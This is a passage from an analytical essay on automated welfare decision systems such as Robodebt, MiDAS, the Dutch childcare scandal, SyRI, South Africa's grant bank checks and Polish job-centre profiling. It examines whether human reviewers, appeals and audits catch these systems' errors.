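If staff had handled the computer's cases with their own 44% error rate, about 17,700 people would have been falsely accused of fraud instead of about 34,200. This suggests that even poor human involvement might have prevented nearly half of the false findings. However, staff may have received different cases, such as those of people who had replied, so the two error rates may not be comparable. Staff also wrongly accused almost 10,000 people in the cases they did handle.

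Michigan's legislature had given the agency the power to find fraud and had set the penalty, but it appears never to have passed a clause that assigned the finding to a computer. Afterwards, at the end of 2017, it passed a law that prevents the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has detected a difference in someone's reported income. An employee must first examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. This duty is stronger than any in New Zealand's or Australia's new laws, but like those laws, it lets the agency decide how many employees do the checking.

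The agency refunded about US$21 million after its review. Claimants also sued for damages, and in July 2022 the state's supreme court allowed their case to go ahead. That October the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

### Dutch officials who followed the rule

People were involved at almost every stage of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and checked afterwards whether they had qualified. In 2013, after fraudsters had used Bulgarian residents' names to claim allowances, politicians demanded a harder line. The authority began using a system that scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores.

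The law required parents to pay part of the cost of care. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share, the authority demanded the whole year's allowance back. Suppose a mother received €9,000 towards care that cost €10,000, but had proof of paying only €900 of her €1,000 share. The authority would have reclaimed all €9,000, whereas under a proportionate rule it might have reclaimed €900, a tenth of the allowance. It often refused normal repayment plans to parents who couldn't pay, because it classed them as deliberate offenders.

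Tens of thousands of families got into trouble in this way, and some lost their homes. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

More reviewers of the same kind would have changed little, because an official who examined the mother's file would have found the proof €100 short. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, had also accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years before it decided in October 2019 that the law had allowed proportionate repayment. Until then, an official who wanted to reclaim only €900 would have had to go against her managers and the courts.

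The risk scores still did harm of their own, because they helped decide which families faced this rule. For some years the system gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in 2021 that officials who received a flagged file got no explanation of the score, so they couldn't tell whether it had been flagged because of a missing invoice or the parent's nationality. Better information for reviewers might have exposed the discrimination earlier. It would have spared some parents an investigation, but those who were investigated would still have faced the repayment rule.

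The Dutch parliament had passed the repayment rules in 2005, but no provision specifically authorised the risk-scoring system. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority for its unlawful use of nationality.

As in Australia, someone inside the agency noticed the problem. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her managers that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but they didn't act on her advice.

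### SyRI, which had both a law and human checks

SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, is the closest case to a legislature deliberately authorising an automated tool. A law in force since 2014 let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data about people, including their work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing. The program searched for combinations that suggested fraud and listed addresses worth investigating.

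Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the program's results before passing them on, and a municipality or agency had to investigate before a report could change anyone's benefit. On paper, this was more careful than New Zealand's automatic suspensions.

The District Court of The Hague nevertheless stopped SyRI in February 2020, because the law violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to reveal how the risk model worked, so neither the court nor the people whose data it used could check it. The law also didn't require the government to tell people that it had reported them as a risk. The court was concerned that the system might discriminate, since the government had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods.

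The analysts couldn't have fixed these problems, because even someone who checked every address perfectly would still have been searching the private data of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. The case shows that a system can be unlawful even if legislators authorised it and gave people a role in it. It offers no evidence on how often reviewers miss a computer's errors, because the court was not deciding whether the results were accurate.

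### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa created its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who lost their incomes in the pandemic. No earlier grant covered working-age adults without work, so automation didn't replace officials who used to decide these claims. However, people can apply for the country's other social grants at an office with help from staff.

The agency checked applications against government databases from the start. It rejected 2.1 million people in the early weeks because their names appeared in the unemployment insurance database, and later said that up to 85% of those rejections (almost 1.8 million) might have been wrong, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*.

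New regulations in April 2022 made the process harsher. Everyone had to apply online, even those who had applied before. A program checked each applicant's bank account every month, and the bank data prevailed if it disagreed with the government databases. The income limit rose from R350 to R624 a month that August. Payments could stop when the year's budget ran out.

The bank check counted money regardless of its purpose. In Daily Maverick, two lawyers who worked on the case give the example of an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral. The program treats the deposits as income and rejects the claim. Asking the applicant about the deposits would have cleared this up, but the application had no place for the answer, and the appeal rules barred new evidence.

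Adding reviewers would have achieved little under those rules, because an official who saw only the bank total would also have rejected the claim. People did decide appeals, on a tribunal appointed by the minister. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that, according to the groups that brought the case, 99% of appeals failed. Some of those appeals must have been weak, but a tribunal that can't consider facts like the funeral can't tell which ones.

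### How far did the number of recipients fall?

The best-known figure for the effect of the 2022 regulations is a fall from 16 million recipients to 5.6 million, which appears in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). This compares the number of people who had benefited in the initial stages, which Justice Twala (2025) put at more than 16 million in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, with the number of approvals in April 2022. His figures show a smaller fall when the rules changed, with approvals dropping from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million in the same period.

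A halving in a month is still a very large drop, but the agency approved 69% of applications in both March and April, so approvals fell in proportion to applications. Millions of people didn't apply again, perhaps because they had no phone or data, didn't know they had to, or thought the lower income limit ruled them out. Some of them were probably ineligible. A reviewer who examined every refusal would not have seen any of their cases, because the program hadn't refused them.

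Refusals mattered more as applicants returned. In March 2023 the agency approved 8.3 million of 14 million applications, or 59%, and refused 5.7 million. Giving each refused person 20 minutes of an official's time once a year would have taken 1.9 million hours, or nearly 1,300 full-time staff. At an assumed R300,000 each, they would have cost about R380 million, roughly 1% of the grant's budget.

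Paying grants to the people whom human checkers found eligible would have cost far more than the checkers' salaries. Every million people approved would have added about R4.4 billion a year at the current rate of R370 a month. According to allAfrica, the department introduced the bank test to stay within its budget of R44 billion for 10.5 million people. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify.

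### What the court decided

Twala ruled on 23 January 2025 that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those on online-only applications, database checks and bank checks. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so the funeral contributions wouldn't count. He also found that the government had used the barriers to keep eligible people out and save money.

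The National Treasury denied any such purpose. It argued that a grant on this scale needs strong protection against fraud, that no other method could test people's means as reliably as the bank test, and that a wider right of appeal would correct mistaken refusals. The bank data were more up to date than the government databases, and Twala accepted that the risk of abuse was large. But the social security agency had itself called the bank test a blunt instrument in its reports. In Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), Kelle Howson, a researcher for one of the groups that sued, says that officials added the barriers after the Treasury had set the budget. That order of events fits the judge's finding better than it fits the Treasury's explanation.

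His order lets people give the agency information in new ways, by applying at its offices and submitting new evidence on appeal. It doesn't require an official to check every refusal, although the offices would need staff to help applicants. The Treasury had objected to the cost of equipping the offices.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. Paying all 18.3 million people at today's rate would cost about R81 billion a year, so the Treasury's figure must include the cost of a larger grant, a higher income limit or both, as well as the cost of more accurate decisions.

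The court reserved judgment. It had still not ruled when officials briefed Parliament on plans for a permanent income support policy, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

South Africa's system is closer to lawful automation than Robodebt was, because published regulations provided for its automated checks. But a minister made those regulations under powers in the Social Assistance Act, and Parliament never voted on the bank test. According to lawyers writing in Daily Maverick, the country's data protection law also limits fully automated decisions and gives people a right to human intervention. Millions of people still went through the bank test, so this general right did not secure human intervention in practice.

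### Legal authority and human checks side by side

| Case | Had legislators authorised the system? | Did officials check results first? | Would more reviewers have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | They had allowed computer decisions, but not debts based on averaging alone | Rarely, after the manual stage | Much of it, if reviewers had payslips and could cancel debts |
| Michigan's MiDAS | They had given the agency power to find fraud, apparently without mentioning computers | No in 40,195 cases; to some extent in 22,589 | Perhaps half the false findings |
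| Dutch childcare benefits | They had passed the repayment rules, but no specific law for the risk scores | Yes | Little, while the repayment rule stood |
| SyRI | Yes | Yes | No, because the harm was to privacy |
| South Africa's grant | A minister had, by regulation | No, and appeals barred new evidence | Some of the wrong refusals, if people could explain their deposits |

None of the five cases fully fits the claim that claimants suffer because legislatures authorise automated decisions without providing people to check them. SyRI had the clearest authority from a legislature, but it also had people to do the checking. Robodebt and MiDAS lacked checks, but their worst decisions went beyond anything legislators had approved. New Zealand's yearly reviews, which Parliament ordered and the ministry understaffed, are a closer match than any of the five.

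That weakens Robodebt as an argument against authorising provisions. Australia's disability act has published rules and a list of the provisions that computers may apply, which would make a secret averaging rule harder to introduce. But a government that ignored legal advice for years might also ignore a duty to employ reviewers, unless a court or an auditor could enforce it quickly.

The cases support a narrower argument for human checks. In Robodebt, MiDAS and the South African grant, the program treated a rough figure as proof, and the claimant had to disprove it. An official who had to obtain evidence before acting would have prevented many of those decisions. The protection would have come from the duty to have evidence, since Robodebt's manual stage shows that officials without that duty can be as wrong as a program. A law could impose the duty on officials and computers alike by forbidding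 an agency to refuse, reduce or reclaim a payment based on an estimate alone.

Such a rule would also force the government to consider the cost early. If Australia had required payslips for each debt, the officials who prepared the 2015 budget would have had to forecast how many debts would remain after that check. Their estimate of the savings would probably have fallen sharply before anyone received a notice.

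### Why famous failures are a poor sample

As with New Zealand's backlog, people know about these cases because they went badly wrong, so the cases can't show how often automation fails or whether systems without checks fail more often. Suppose 80 automated welfare systems have no human checks and 20 do, and one in 20 of each kind ends in scandal. Four of the five scandals would involve systems without checks, and someone who looked only at the scandals might blame the missing checks, although they made no difference. If checks instead halved the risk of a scandal from 10% to 5%, there would be eight scandals without checks and one with them. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing how many systems had no checks, including those that didn't end in scandal.

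The sample probably also leaves out many failures that drew little attention. A program that underpays 300 people by A$15 a week may never attract a lawyer. The five cases came to light in countries with independent courts, active journalists, and organisations willing to sue on behalf of poor people. Where those are missing, a worse system could run for longer without anyone outside the agency hearing about it.

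Lists of automation scandals also distort the picture because they naturally include few cases in which people were the main problem. Britain's flawed guidance on carers' earnings did similar damage to Robodebt on a smaller scale, but it rarely appears on these lists because officials were applying it. The Dutch childcare scandal appears on most of them because of its risk scores, which may be why people so often blame an algorithm for a repayment rule that legislators wrote and judges upheld.

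A public register of automated systems, like the one in Chaney's bill, would help if it also covered systems that had caused no trouble and recorded how many of each system's decisions an official had checked. Researchers could then draw systems at random from the register and compare their error rates, including errors nobody had complained about.

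## Whether human reviewers catch a computer's mistakes

A register could record that officials had checked 50,000 decisions without recording whether they had found any mistakes. Poland's labour ministry counted how often its staff overruled a computer and found that its staff almost never did.

### Poland's job centres

Under a 2014 law, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, such as training or money to start a business. A program chose each person's profile by adding up points for the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from registration records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview.

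The sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that each answer earned up to eight points, and that more points meant poorer prospects. Anyone with more than 59 went into the third profile, which held about a third of the unemployed. These people lost access to nearly all the regular programmes, but they kept free health insurance and no longer had to look for work.

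The program only added up points, so it was a rules-based system. A counsellor could check the sum, but couldn't look up whether training would be wasted on someone with 60 points.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that 49.3% of counsellors overrode the computer at least once, but that they changed only 0.58% of profiles. This doesn't show how many mistakes they missed, because that also depends on how many profiles were wrong. If 5% were wrong, the overrides could have corrected at most 12% of them.

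Overruling the program took effort and carried a risk. The counsellor had to type a justification, the software recorded the change, and the ministry could inspect it. A warning on the screen reminded counsellors of this. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, so writing even a short justification would have made it much longer. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

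The ministry also gave counsellors a narrow idea of what the override was for. Its training materials said they could use it when a person's attitude didn't match his answers, and advised them to hide the questionnaire so that people couldn't cheat. The people being assessed, who were most likely to notice a wrongly recorded answer, therefore never saw what was recorded, and they had no right of appeal.

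A better profile might not have led to any help either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) point out in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that in 2011, before the ministry designed the tool, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any of the programmes in question.

The 0.58% doesn't count the influence counsellors had before the program calculated the score. Suppose Dana, a jobseeker in Poland, had 56 points from her other answers and told her counsellor she doubted she would find work without the job centre. The counsellor could record that she had no chance and expected the agency to find her a job, which added seven points, or that she had a chance but needed support, which added none. Dana would be in the third profile with 63 points and in the second with 56. A counsellor who wanted to help her could therefore influence her profile by choosing which answer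 to record, without using the override.

Counsellors could also use this freedom against people. The list of obstacles to finding work left out homelessness, and counsellors sometimes made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score.

In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, AlgorithmWatch reports. Counsellors still accepted its results in individual cases, which suggests that workload and fear mattered more than automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that researchers have concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on computers and neglected the conditions in which officials work. If she is right, extra staff would improve oversight more than Green's argument suggests.

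The scheme ended for other reasons. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that it could lead to discrimination. Women got an extra point because of their sex, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to land in the third profile. A counsellor who saw one person at a time could not see this pattern, which an auditor could find in the totals. The Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in the act which data the tool could use. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

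### What people do with a computer's advice

Poland's figures don't show whether counsellors overruled the program in the right cases. Experiments can test whether people do this, because the researchers know how good the computer's advice is.

Green ran some of the best-known experiments before he argued against relying on reviewers. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) paid online workers to read short profiles of criminal defendants and predict how likely each was to miss their trial or be arrested before it. Some participants also saw a computer's risk score. When the score was higher than a participant would otherwise have predicted, it had a 25.9% stronger effect on predictions for Black defendants than for white defendants. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports that participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the score for Black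 defendants and 21.5% less likely to go below it.

Green and Chen's second set of experiments, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added loan applications and tested six ways of presenting the score. Seeing the score made people's predictions more accurate in almost every version. But participants couldn't tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and in all but one version they relied on the score no less when it performed badly. The participants were online workers, not judges or loan officers, so the percentages don't carry over directly to officials.

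*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who did well.

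About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the program could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the biased program as often as the fair one, and they followed neither very closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that when a program graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. The researchers call this reluctance to accept a computer's advice algorithm aversion, and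 say they found no automation bias.

The biased program still changed the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those using the fair program favoured neither sex, and those using the biased program favoured men. These findings are compatible, because a program that sways only one choice in ten can skew the overall result if it always pushes the same way.

Being willing to disagree with the computer is therefore not enough to catch its mistakes. Polish counsellors hardly ever overruled the computer, while these professionals did so constantly and earned no more than colleagues who had no program. A high override rate does not prove that an agency's oversight is good, because its officials might be disagreeing at random.

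Earlier Dutch experiments, which Gaudeul and colleagues cite, also found no general deference to computers. Participants judged a teacher's performance after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and they followed a computer's prediction no more than a human expert's. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, they didn't find this pattern. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers may be less alert where there has been no such scandal.

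Reviewers cannot detect some biases by looking at a single file. In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, sometimes with suggestions from a simulated AI that favoured a particular race. Their choices mirrored its bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so choosing any three of those four was defensible. The researchers could see the discrimination only by adding up many choices, as the Polish auditors did.

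Hour-long experiments also can't show what happens when checking becomes someone's job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and the tutors liked being able to share findings with each other, but they still doubted whether their work mattered. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, and a benefits official might check five cases in a morning. But an official who never learns whether an override helped the claimant has the same reason to stop trying.

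None of these experiments asked anyone to check a benefit calculation against payslips and the legislation, which is what most reviews of welfare decisions would involve. That job should be easier than judging a prediction. But Michigan's agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in which its staff had taken part, so involving an official in a factual decision does not guarantee that mistakes are caught.

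### Two British benefit tools

Britain's benefits department, DWP, uses its Online Medical Matching Tool when people apply for Employment and Support Allowance because of illness or disability. The tool suggests a match, and an official reviews the case and decides. According to Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, DWP acknowledged the risk of automation bias in its risk assessment, saying that the official's decision could become less meaningful if she simply accepts the suggestion.

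Suppose a man writes that he has back pain and sometimes faints, and the tool picks up only the back pain. An official who reads the man's words will probably notice the fainting, but one who looks only at the tool's suggested match won't. Faas and colleagues stress that a checker's judgement needs to be at least partly independent of the system. DWP could protect that independence by showing officials the tool's suggestion only after they have read the claimant's words and chosen a match.

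The admission also matters legally, because Article 22C may apply if officials only accept the suggestion. Knowing how often officials reject a suggestion, and how long they spend on each, would help settle whether it applies.

The other tool is a machine learning model that helps to select Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff go through a person's whole claim. DWP confirmed in 2026 that it was testing the model. The department says these reviews have already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. Its critics at the Administrative Fairness Lab stress that only 21% of reviews find a payment error.

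Both figures could be right, since a review programme can save a lot of money even if most of the people it examines have done nothing wrong. Both describe the reviews in general, so neither seems to measure the model. At 21%, officials examine nearly four correct claims for every error they find. If the model raised the rate to 35%, they would examine fewer than two, which would spare many claimants a stressful review.

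The critics also worry about which claimants the model will choose. According to International Business Times UK, they say earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. DWP keeps some of the model's criteria secret to prevent benefit abuse, so people may not learn why it chose them.

DWP promises that its staff will decide every case the model selects, which protects claimants from losing money because of a score alone. But an official who finds nothing wrong with a disabled woman's claim can't tell from her file whether the model selects too many disabled people, and he never sees the claims it doesn't select.

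DWP could test whether officials catch the model's mistakes by choosing one review in five at random and not telling officials which ones. The random reviews would show how many errors officials find without the model's help, and which kinds of claimant it picks too often or misses. Officials also couldn't treat being picked by the model as a sign of guilt, because they wouldn't know which claimants it had picked. Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's most senior civil servant, has said the department will consider alternatives if the model doesn't perform as expected, and the random reviews would give it something to compare the model with.

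### What reviewers need, and what a law can require

Many laws require "meaningful" human involvement but leave courts to work out what that means, and courts have had few chances to do so. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) tried to clarify the term with guidance. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the complaint that "scarce precedents" in European and national courts make the task harder. A legislature could spell out the conditions itself.

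The authority to override the computer is the easiest thing to write into law, since it takes one sentence. Reviewers can't do much without it, as the assessors bound by Australia's aged care tool have found. But Polish counsellors had this authority and hardly used it, so a law that grants only the authority may change very little.

Reviewers also need enough time for each case. The evidence for this comes mostly from the field, since none of the experiments varied how much time people had. An agency could test it by extending a trial like the one Green's approach would require. Once the trial had established which of 500 proposed suspensions were wrong, a second group of officials could review the same files at five minutes each instead of 20, which would take about 42 more hours of work. If they caught nearly as many errors, the agency could safely employ fewer reviewers.

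If a law sets a minimum review time, it should apply to the average across cases, because some cases take seconds and others an afternoon. Poland's ministry got its interview lengths from the job centres' software, so publishing such figures need not be expensive. Officials could still meet the minimum by leaving files open while they did something else, but a cap on the number of cases per reviewer would be harder to get around.

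A reviewer also needs information that the program didn't have, but South Africa's appeal rules barred reviewers from considering it. A law could require the agency to show claimants the facts it has recorded about them, let them add an explanation, and have the reviewer read it before refusing or stopping a payment. If Dana could see her record, she would probably be the first to notice that it listed twice her real wages. German law already covers part of this with its duty to consider the facts a claimant provides.

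Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The hiring and banking professionals complained that they got no such feedback, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A law could require the agency to tell officials whenever an internal review or tribunal reverses a decision they approved, which it could do with an automatic message.

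Protecting reviewers from punishment for disagreeing is the hardest condition to legislate. Kentucky's courts had used risk assessments since 1976, so when the state later added recommendations, the economist Alex Albright could study their effect separately. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains that a recommendation may change how decision-makers weigh the consequences of their choices. A judge who follows the recommendation can point to it if the defendant commits a crime, while a judge who departs from it has to defend the choice alone. A benefits official who restores a payment that later turns out to be fraudulent is in a similar position.

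Leaving overrides unrecorded would protect officials who disagree with the computer, but it would also hide overrides made out of prejudice. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode a fair program partly to suit their own prejudices, and recommend that agencies monitor results and let users justify their overrides. In Poland, only counsellors who disagreed with the computer had to explain themselves, so agreeing was always quicker and safer. A law could remove that difference by requiring a one-line reason for every adverse decision, whether or not the official accepts the computer's result, and by having inspectors sample agreements as often as overrides. It could also ban targets for agreeing with the computer, though it couldn't stop a manager from quietly preferring staff who never cause delays.

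Managers can undermine every one of these conditions without breaking the law, so a legislature might also require the agency to test its reviewers. The agency could slip copies of old files, some with known errors and some without, into reviewers' ordinary work, and publish how many errors they caught and how many correct results they wrongly changed. The correct files are needed because an official who overruled every decision would catch all the errors. The test would have to continue for as long as the system ran, as Spatola's findings imply.

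## Whether appeals and audits find what case review misses

Even reviewers who do well in tests will miss some wrong decisions, so appeals and audits have to catch them after they take effect. Appeals find errors, including some that an agency has denied for years, but so few people appeal that the agency can treat each ruling as an isolated case. An audit can show how often a program makes errors and why, but auditors can usually only recommend changes, and they can't examine a program that nobody has told them about.

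### How few people appeal

Robodebt is an unusual case where the share of wrong decisions that reached a tribunal can be measured, because the government eventually admitted that the debts had no legal basis. Carney puts that share at one in 2,000 of the 794,000 debts, or roughly 400 cases. At its peak, the program sent out about 500 notices per hour of a 40-hour week, so it sent more notices in one hour than the tribunal reviewed during the entire scheme.

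Because nobody had labelled these appeals as Robodebt cases, staff counting them for the Royal Commission had to open the debt files and look for people whose recorded earnings were suspiciously identical every fortnight. They couldn't do the same for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people lost an internal review and then gave up.

People had several reasons to give up. The department made them go through two internal reviews before they could appeal, although the law required only one. It now allows itself 49 days for the formal review and sometimes takes much longer. During Robodebt it also avoided or delayed making the formal final decision needed for an appeal. Without that decision, a claimant could keep arguing with the department or abandon her complaint.

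The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to how often a program is wrong. About 210 of the roughly 400 Robodebt cases ended in a ruling against the method. In South Africa, 99% of appeals over the relief grant reportedly failed, probably in large part because the tribunal couldn't consider new evidence. There aren't enough figures on Australia's aged care reviews or New Zealand's welfare complaints to make a similar comparison.

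### What the rulings against Robodebt changed

As early as 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard challenges to Australian government decisions, ruled that the department couldn't legally enforce a debt based on averaged income. By Carney's count, the government appealed none of the 210 or so similar rulings.

By not appealing these defeats, the department kept them out of public view and gave up only the debt at issue in each case, leaving the others in place. The tribunal's first level held hearings in private and didn't publish its reasons, while the second held public hearings and published its reasons. Winning an appeal would have let the department carry on with the tribunal's approval, but losing would have produced a public ruling against the whole scheme.

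The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reported the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the commission she had never read the key 2017 ruling. If she hadn't read it, her staff are unlikely to have been applying it.

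The scheme lasted until November 2019, when the Federal Court ruled that a debt of this kind was unlawful. Legal aid lawyers had helped bring the case. In a later judgment, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the court wrote that the hardship "could have been avoided had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions".

The Ombudsman, the body best placed to examine the whole scheme, also failed. It had strong powers to investigate, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the Ombudsman hadn't used them and had kept its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. Carney describes a culture of "keeping in with government". The Commission listed the department's lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that might have ended the scheme "but did not or could not".

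Robodebt's appeals therefore did detect the error, and the failure came afterwards. A law could require an agency that loses such a case either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position, for example within 60 days. At its peak, Robodebt would still have sent about 170,000 more notices in that time, so the agency should also have to stop making decisions of that kind until it has chosen between the two.

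### What the new tribunal can do

Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024 and closed some of these gaps. The president of the new Administrative Review Tribunal can send an important case to a senior panel, and other members must take the panel's rulings into account. The tribunal can publish its reasons without naming the claimant. When the tribunal sees a problem that affects many people, its president must inform the ministers and agencies concerned. An agency then has three months to report what it has done, but it does not have to fix the problem.

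The public still sees little of this work. The tribunal finished 4,358 social security cases between 14 October 2024 and 30 June 2025, and by the end of July it had published 104 social security decisions, about one for every 42 cases. Hearings at the second level are now private too, so the public depends on the tribunal to publish important rulings.

The first test of the new powers went fairly well. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal found that the department had apparently assigned a claimant's wages to the wrong payment fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly, in contrast to its response to the Robodebt rulings. The new president then referred the issue to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, which decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry.

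But both tribunals missed another fault. From April 2022, the program that cancelled unemployment payments when people didn't meet their obligations no longer matched the law. The department eventually noticed the mismatch itself and paused the cancellations. The Ombudsman later listed inadequate quality checks among the causes. In December 2025 the department promised that officials would again take part in every such cancellation.

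Carney doesn't explain why the tribunals missed it. One possible reason is that people who lose a payment for not responding are among the least likely to appeal. An auditor could have compared a few hundred cancellations with the amended law without anyone having to complain.

### A hundred appeals or a thousand files

Suppose a program makes 100,000 decisions in a year, 2,000 of them are wrong, and 5% of the people wronged appeal. The tribunal receives 100 justified appeals, about two a week, spread among different members. If 1% of the people with correct decisions also appeal, the tribunal hears 1,080 cases and the agency wins 91% of them. A minister could truthfully say that the tribunal upholds nine decisions in ten, and nobody could tell from this that another 1,900 people had received wrong decisions.

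Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions at random. She should find about 20 wrong ones, an error rate of 2%. The usual margin for chance error is about twice the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000, or 0.9 percentage points either way, so she would report that roughly 1% to 3% of all decisions were wrong.

The audit directly helps only the 20 people in the sample, fewer than the appeals do. Its main benefit is finding the cause of the errors. If 12 of the 20 errors came from employers reporting four weeks' pay as if it were earned in two, the agency could search its records for the same pattern. It would find about 1,200 people, including Dana, even if she had never complained.

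A random sample works less well when a fault affects few people, as the table shows.

| People wronged, out of 100,000 | Appeals if 5% of them appeal | Appeals at Robodebt's rate | Errors expected in a sample of 1,000 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 1 | 20 | Almost certain |
| 200 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 87% |
| 50 | 2 or 3 | Almost none | 0.5 | About 40% |

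An auditor will probably miss a fault that hurts 50 people, but the fault could still lead to two or three appeals. One determined claimant with a good lawyer can expose it, if the agency then looks for others harmed in the same way. At Robodebt's rate of appeal, there would probably be no such claimant among the 50.

The auditor can improve her chances by sampling only decisions that refuse, cut or stop a payment. If there are 10,000 of those and they include all 2,000 errors, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 errors. A fault that hurt 50 people would turn up about five times. She would need a second sample to find people the program had paid too much, and neither sample would include people who never applied.

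An audit's findings also depend on what the auditor compares the decisions with. Dana's file contains only the wrong wage figure, so an auditor who read only the file would approve the cut to her payment. Asking claimants for payslips might take three hours a case, or two people's work for a year. The auditor must also check the program's rules against the law. Robodebt's program was designed to average incomes, so checking only whether it followed its own rules would have found nothing wrong.

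### The Swedish and Dutch audits

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) examines automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner drivers' permits, and includes a survey of other agencies. The 13 agencies that replied made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Computers made 121 million of these with no human involvement, all using rules-based systems.

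The auditors found that automation had given people faster decisions without raising administrative costs, and had helped agencies treat similar cases alike. They advised the transport agency to consider automating more of its permit decisions. But they also found that the three agencies they studied checked too few of the fully automated decisions afterwards and did too little manual checking of cases with a high risk of fraud or error. The auditors saw a risk that agencies had too often given low priority to resources for this work.

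Twelve of the 13 agencies had found errors in their automated processes. They learned of wrong decisions as often from members of the public or case officers as from their own checks, according to *Riksrevisionens rapport om automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2021), a report by the Swedish parliament's constitutional committee (Konstitutionsutskottet). This suggests that an agency whose claimants rarely complain will miss many of its errors. The three agencies in the main study had found no programming mistakes in the processes examined, and traced their wrong decisions to other causes, such as incorrect information.

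The auditors relied on case studies and a survey, so they couldn't estimate how many of the year's 121 million decisions were wrong. A hypothetical error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 121,000 wrong decisions. Because even a low rate could produce that many errors, checking a small random sample in each agency would have been worthwhile.

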